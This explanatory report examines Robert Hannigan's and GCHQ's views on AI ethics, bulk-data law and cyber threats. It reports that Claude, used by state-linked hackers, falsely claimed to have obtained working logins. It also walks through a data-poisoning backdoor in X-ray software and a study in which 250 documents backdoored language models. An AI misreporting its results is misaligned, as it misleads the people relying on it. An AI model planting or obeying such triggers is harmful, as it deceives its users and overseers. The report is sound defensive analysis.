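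The first ethical problem GCHQ discusses is unfairness. Software that learned mostly from white men's voices, for example, may work badly for everyone else. GCHQ also worries about people losing control of decisions, though it accepts that some cyber defences must act before a human could respond. Another problem is that nobody may be able to explain how a complex model reached its answer. GCHQ reports opposing views on whether more automated analysis will intrude more on privacy, or less because people will need to read less.

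In response, GCHQ promises a code of practice for its developers, training for all staff, more diverse teams and a way to refer difficult cases to senior people. It says software will flag material for an analyst rather than make decisions about individuals by itself, as the RUSI study recommended. It also says it has had an Ethics Counsellor, a senior official who advises staff at every level, since 2014, the year Hannigan arrived.

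The paper omits what an outsider would most need to judge these promises. GCHQ does not publish the code itself, say how often its tools make mistakes, or name any use of AI that it has ruled out for good. Even its refusal to let software make decisions about individuals is based on the technology "not yet" being good enough. The paper describes GCHQ's support for the armed forces but not what AI might do in that work.

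GCHQ had earlier set itself a stricter standard for explaining how its software works. In an undated article for about:intel, apparently written before the RUSI study came out in 2020, it said it would want to explain the detailed mathematics and data behind software that ranks seized material for analysts. By 2021 it accepted that this would not always be possible, and planned to rely on testing as well.

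Critics of the paper, writing on the same website, about:intel, argued that GCHQ had chosen vague ethics over human rights law. GCHQ describes fairness as something "we all know when we experience it", which gives a developer little guidance. Human rights law requires an assessment of which rights a tool affects and whether the interference is lawful, and it gives people a way to complain. The critics also thought GCHQ's test of necessity, whether it could reasonably get the information another way, was too narrow, because a tool might be the only way to learn something and still be unacceptable in a democracy.

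Hannigan's remarks fit the critics' last point quite well. He said a democratic society could not accept the monitoring of everyone's Facebook account. He did not argue that it would be useless, or that the agencies had a better method. GCHQ's hope of using AI to find networks of fake accounts could meet the same objection, because the software may have to examine many real accounts to find the fake ones. GCHQ does not say where it would get the data.

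Hannigan and GCHQ agree that intelligence work needs public trust. But in his remarks on law and consent, he doesn't discuss biased training data or unexplainable models, which take up much of GCHQ's paper. Two years after the paper appeared, Anderson said he was impressed by the agencies' internal work on AI ethics and hoped they could publish more of it. GCHQ is not known to have published a fuller account.

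### What a model can infer

Hannigan's distinction between collection and surveillance works best when a computer merely stores data until a person searches it, but a model can do much more with the data before anyone looks. Suppose an agency holds three public datasets: local news stories, recordings of community meetings and a register of company directors. Each might pass the 2024 test. A model that combined them might work out that a shopkeeper probably belongs to a small religious group and has fallen out with his brother, even though he never published either fact and no analyst has opened a file on him.

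GCHQ says it assesses necessity and proportionality both when it uses operational data to train software and when it applies the software. It says the Commissioner's inspectors can audit those assessments. Data protection and human rights law also apply. If GCHQ ran the model on intercepted messages, the rules for interception would apply too.

The controls on acquiring and keeping data are still much stricter than the controls on what a model infers from it. A judge approves the dataset, but nobody outside the agency has to approve each new inference. The 2024 reform may widen this gap. Under the plan Anderson endorsed, analysts would no longer have to record a justification for examining data in the low-privacy category. That makes sense when an analyst looks up a newspaper article, but less so when a model builds a profile from thousands of articles. Anderson thought a dataset's intended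 use might be relevant to whether it belonged in that category, but the agencies had not developed the point and he did not pursue it.

GCHQ describes training data as "baked in" to the finished model, so deleting a dataset when its warrant ends may not remove what the model learned from it. This matters little for a translation tool but a good deal for a model that has learned which kinds of people to flag. GCHQ doesn't say in its paper what should happen to such a model.

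Anderson suggested that the law might have to focus less on how agencies acquire and keep bulk data and more on how they use it, and to protect people from unfair treatment as well as loss of privacy. He thought the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, might need a larger role in overseeing the agencies. He expected AI and other changes to require a complete replacement of the Investigatory Powers Act for the 2030s.

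## How does he judge the threat from AI and the risk of falling behind?

Hannigan was more worried about AI in 2023 and 2025 than in 2021. He worries more about people losing the ability to tell what is true, and about governments and companies relying on AI systems that somebody has tampered with, than about hackers using AI, which was never his main concern. He has said little about whether Britain is falling behind its rivals. He appears not to have commented publicly on the most capable AI models of 2026 or on how fast intelligence agencies are adopting them.

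### Hackers and AI in 2021

At the LORCA event in 2021, Hannigan said he had seen "virtually no evidence" of criminal groups or terrorists using AI, "with a couple of exceptions" that he didn't identify in the remarks Hellard reported. He thought people were confusing AI with automation. A program that sends one fraudulent email to a million addresses is only automated, whereas one that learned from the replies and rewrote its emails to get more of them would be using AI.

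He also argued that AI wasn't worth the trouble for state hackers. His example was the attack on customers of SolarWinds, an American software company. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates, which thousands of organisations had installed. The hackers, whom the American and British governments linked to Russian intelligence, then spied on a much smaller number of chosen victims. Hannigan said the operation appeared "hand-curated". He could see why spies who wanted to stay hidden would work that way, and thought using AI on such a scale would probably have been risky for them.

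This makes sense for espionage. A spy inside a government network wants to stay there for months, and one mistake by the software could expose the operation. But a gang that sends ransom demands to hundreds of companies can succeed even if most of them don't pay, and it has to announce itself to get paid. Hannigan's argument about risk therefore doesn't cover most criminals. For them, he could point only to the lack of evidence that they were using AI. That could change quickly, and he expected hackers to start using AI in the near future.

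He was just as sceptical about cyber terrorism a year later. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that it takes long commitment and a lot of knowledge, that terrorists have traditionally wanted spectacular attacks, and that it is hard to do lasting damage through a computer. He admitted that the tools were getting cheaper and could now be bought as a service. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks worried him more "by a long way". He didn't connect AI with either kind of attack.

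### How the 2021 judgement has held up

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. If Anthropic identified the hackers correctly, at least one state had judged AI worth using for espionage.

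The same case supports part of what Hannigan said about risk. The hackers relied on a commercial service run by Anthropic, which could see what they were doing, banned their accounts and alerted the victims. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. A group working by hand might have stayed hidden longer. However, outsiders hear only about campaigns that are detected, so this one doesn't show how often hackers who use AI go undetected.

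In 2026 AI also became very good at finding software flaws that can let an intruder in. Anthropic disclosed in April that a new model, Mythos, had found thousands of them. According to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned in May that frontier models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner's cyber abilities, and worked faster, on a greater scale and at lower cost.

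When someone finds a software flaw, the developer can fix it, but an attacker may exploit it first or target customers who haven't installed the fix. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but if AI greatly increases the number of known flaws and that share stays the same, the number exploited will grow just as fast.

Some officials have been calmer, including Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, who said in April 2026 that he didn't consider AI a national security threat at present. In Black Country Radio's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, he said that new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities. Hannigan's tone in 2021 was similar. But the number of vulnerabilities matters even if every attack is of a familiar type. For example, a hospital whose two technicians can repair twenty flaws a month can't keep up when the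 list grows to two hundred.

By December, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). The term could cover anything from using AI to draft an email to using it to run the whole attack, so it is weak evidence of how much difference AI made.

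Hannigan's judgement described 2021 reasonably well, but it is badly out of date for 2026. He does not appear to have revised it in public.

### False content, killer robots and regulators

By June 2023, Hannigan thought AI brought "a whole new level of threat". He told the University of Oxford that misinformation could undermine trust "on an industrial scale" and that people increasingly had no way of knowing what was false.

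He called the danger "the undermining of the credibility of everything", which includes people doubting genuine evidence as well as believing fakes. If a journalist publishes a real recording of a minister taking a bribe, the minister can say it was faked, and many voters will believe him if they know that anyone can fake a voice. Better software for spotting fakes would help only if voters trusted whoever ran it. Hannigan said there was good research on building trust, but that much more needed to be done.

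He thought ideas about killer robots distracted from this more urgent threat. That part of his view has held up less well. In her May 2026 lecture, GCHQ's director Anne Keast-Butler described warfare as increasingly "AI-enabled, and automated" in conflicts from Ukraine to Iran, according to the text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). This doesn't count against him if he meant robots that rebel against their makers, but the worry now looks much less fanciful if he meant weapons that choose their own targets. Governments can also work on both problems, since mostly different officials write rules for weapons and deal with faked videos.

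In the same interview, Hannigan called the record on regulating technology "awful" and said regulators and politicians "lack the skills to understand what they are regulating". He also complained that technology companies, for commercial reasons, withheld data that would help security. He didn't say which rules he wanted or how regulators should acquire the skills.

In 2016 Hannigan wanted elected politicians to set the limits on surveillance after GCHQ explained what different rules would allow. This view of democratic control is harder to defend when politicians don't understand the technology, because they have to trust the explanation of the agency they are supposed to limit.

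### Cyber operations in war

Hannigan thinks countries overestimate what they can do with cyber attacks, just as they overestimate their armies. He had not expected a "digital 9/11" when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and gave several reasons why none came. Russia had used Ukraine as a testing ground for more than ten years, and it launched a "barrage of attacks" shortly before the invasion. It also expected to win quickly and use Ukraine's telephone networks and infrastructure itself, so it did not want to destroy them. A cyber attack can also spread beyond its target and harm the country that launched it.

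He concluded that such attacks are most effective "in the run-up to a conflict", though Russia continued them during the war. He said that states should conduct cyber operations only within an ethical framework that spares civilians, but recognised that a country willing to bomb hospitals is unlikely to worry about cutting off people's electricity.

In a 2025 interview, Hannigan told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had kept going because governments, companies and talented citizens had worked together. It had also moved data to cloud services outside the country, out of reach of Russian missiles. He remembered governments being very nervous about the cloud ten years earlier.

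Hannigan has not publicly applied these views on cyber operations to AI, but some of them probably carry over. AI gives an invader who wants to use a telephone network no new reason to wreck it. The ethical rule of sparing civilians would become harder to follow, because it requires finding out what else depends on a system before attacking it. If software chose and attacked targets in seconds, nobody would have time to discover that an army base shared its power supply with a hospital. His claim about timing is less likely to hold. If AI makes attacks much quicker and cheaper to prepare, an army could launch many more of them after the fighting starts.

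### Building first and securing later

When The Cipher Brief asked Hannigan in October 2025 how worried he was about AI, he said he was "really concerned that we don't repeat the mistakes of the past", rather than talking about hackers' use of the technology. For 20 or 30 years, he explained, companies had built the digital economy on software and hardware that nobody had designed with security in mind, and everyone was now dealing with the consequences. Most countries were starting to require products to be secure by design, but he thought this would take years. He wanted businesses and governments to adopt AI securely the first time.

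Events in 2026 support what he said about the past, as many of the flaws AI now finds are in software that people have used for years. The NCSC expects a "forced correction" in which organisations have to clear their backlog of old, insecure systems, according to the law firm Skadden (2026), which interviewed GCHQ's director of legal affairs for a podcast. Hannigan's company sells help with such problems, but his diagnosis matches the NCSC's.

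"Secure by design" is harder to define for AI than for ordinary software, where a programmer who finds a mistake can rewrite the faulty line. A model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no single line to correct.

### How data poisoning works

Data poisoning is the AI danger that Hannigan has raised most consistently, in both 2021 and 2025. In 2021 he said it could lead a machine "to do something completely wrong", and mentioned driverless cars and medical diagnosis. He cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on chest X-rays. The following invented case shows how poisoning could affect software that reads them:

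1. A company collects 100,000 X-rays that doctors have labelled "healthy" or "diseased".
2. Someone with access to the collection adds a few hundred images of diseased lungs, each with the same faint mark in one corner and the label "healthy".
3. The software learns the real signs of disease from the rest of the collection. It also learns that the mark means "healthy".
4. The company tests the software on ordinary X-rays. None has the mark, so it passes.
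5. Months later a hospital scans a patient with lung disease, and the image has the mark. The software reports that the patient is healthy.

Engineers call this a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present. Poisoning can also be cruder. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes attackers who swap labels to make the model worse at everything. Ordinary testing has a good chance of catching this, but it can easily miss a backdoor.

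Hannigan mentioned two related problems. Someone can alter an X-ray to fool software that was trained on good data, and careless labelling can teach software the wrong thing even when nobody intends harm. A hospital would need different precautions against each, because guarding the training data doesn't stop someone from altering an image afterwards, and background checks on staff don't catch honest labelling mistakes.

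### How little poison a language model needs

Many researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. For a language model trained on a billion documents, even 0.1% would be a million. In October 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that challenged this assumption. Anthropic worked on it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the Alan Turing Institute, GCHQ's research partner since 2015.

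The researchers trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, and gave some of the smaller ones half or double the usual amount of clean text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The researchers trained three models for every combination to allow for chance, then tested the models on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase.

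A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably work on any model, but 250 worked on models of all four sizes. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this did not protect them. The full paper on the experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

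These results make Hannigan's worry more plausible than it was in 2021, but they have important limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. Earlier research had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules, and Anthropic didn't know whether a small, fixed number of documents would be enough to do this. It also didn't know whether the pattern would hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters, a small size by today's standards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that such studies had tested only what chatbots write. A poisoned agent might do more damage because it can send messages or change files.

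An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Developers filter what they collect from the web, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that a small number of documents could work only if they survive this filtering. Anthropic thought getting documents into the data was a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed. It also thought defenders had some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to his documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. Defenders can remove suspicious material before training, limit its influence during training, or check the model afterwards.

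Hannigan hasn't said how data poisoning might affect an intelligence agency. But the 2024 change to the Investigatory Powers Act made it easier for the agencies to train models on public text, and much of that text comes from websites where a hostile state can publish. An agency that gets such data faster needs to check it more carefully.

### China and the risk of falling behind

In 2022 Hannigan recalled saying, when he started at GCHQ, that the two big challenges of the next 50 years would be managing a declining Russia and a rising China. He thought China was much the harder of the two, because it was "a complex mixture of opportunity and challenge".

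He also thought that much of the answer lay outside the agencies, in industrial policy, investment decisions and regulation. He said regulating China's technological ambitions was "not core intelligence work". He was discussing great-power rivalry and did not mention AI, so his remarks don't show whether he thinks GCHQ is keeping up with its Chinese counterparts. In the same answer, he warned against giving up core skills when priorities change, as governments had done with Russia after the Cold War.

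Keast-Butler has spoken with much more urgency. In her 2026 lecture she said there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data, and called China a "tech superpower". She didn't say how large the lead was or how anyone would know when the window had closed, so outsiders can't test the claim. She thought Britain could use the best foreign technology if it managed its suppliers and data carefully, and she didn't want it to build everything itself.

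GCHQ's main defensive plan is a national system in which AI agents would detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure, airlines and telecoms companies. GCHQ expects it to be working within five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, called that timeline startling because attackers would be using frontier models long before then. He told businesses to close their existing gaps now, and Keast-Butler also asked them to act immediately. Hannigan had said in 2025 that government could not defend everybody, which is consistent with the plan if it protects only the most important networks.

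At the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, warned of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption" as defenders hurried to repair flaws that AI had found. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release* that she wanted developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release. Metreweli also warned that AI might give people faster access to chemical and biological weapons, which Hannigan had ranked far above cyber terrorism in 2022. She called for mechanisms to keep AI under human control because she believed AI systems would soon be improving themselves.

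Metreweli said regulation would lag behind the technology, so developers should adopt a moral framework without waiting for the law to require it. Hannigan had also judged regulators inadequate, but in 2023 he said the answer was to get better at regulating. He was closer to her on cooperation. In 2025 he said it was a bad time for cooperation between states, but that securing cyberspace was in everyone's interests and some work on AI security already crossed borders.

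Staying ahead can conflict with adopting AI securely. Suppose GCHQ could have a new translation model in January, or in July after checking whether its training data had been poisoned. Waiting would leave analysts with a worse tool for six months, and a rival might not wait. Hannigan's warning in 2025 suggests that he would do the checks, but he hasn't said how long a delay he would accept.
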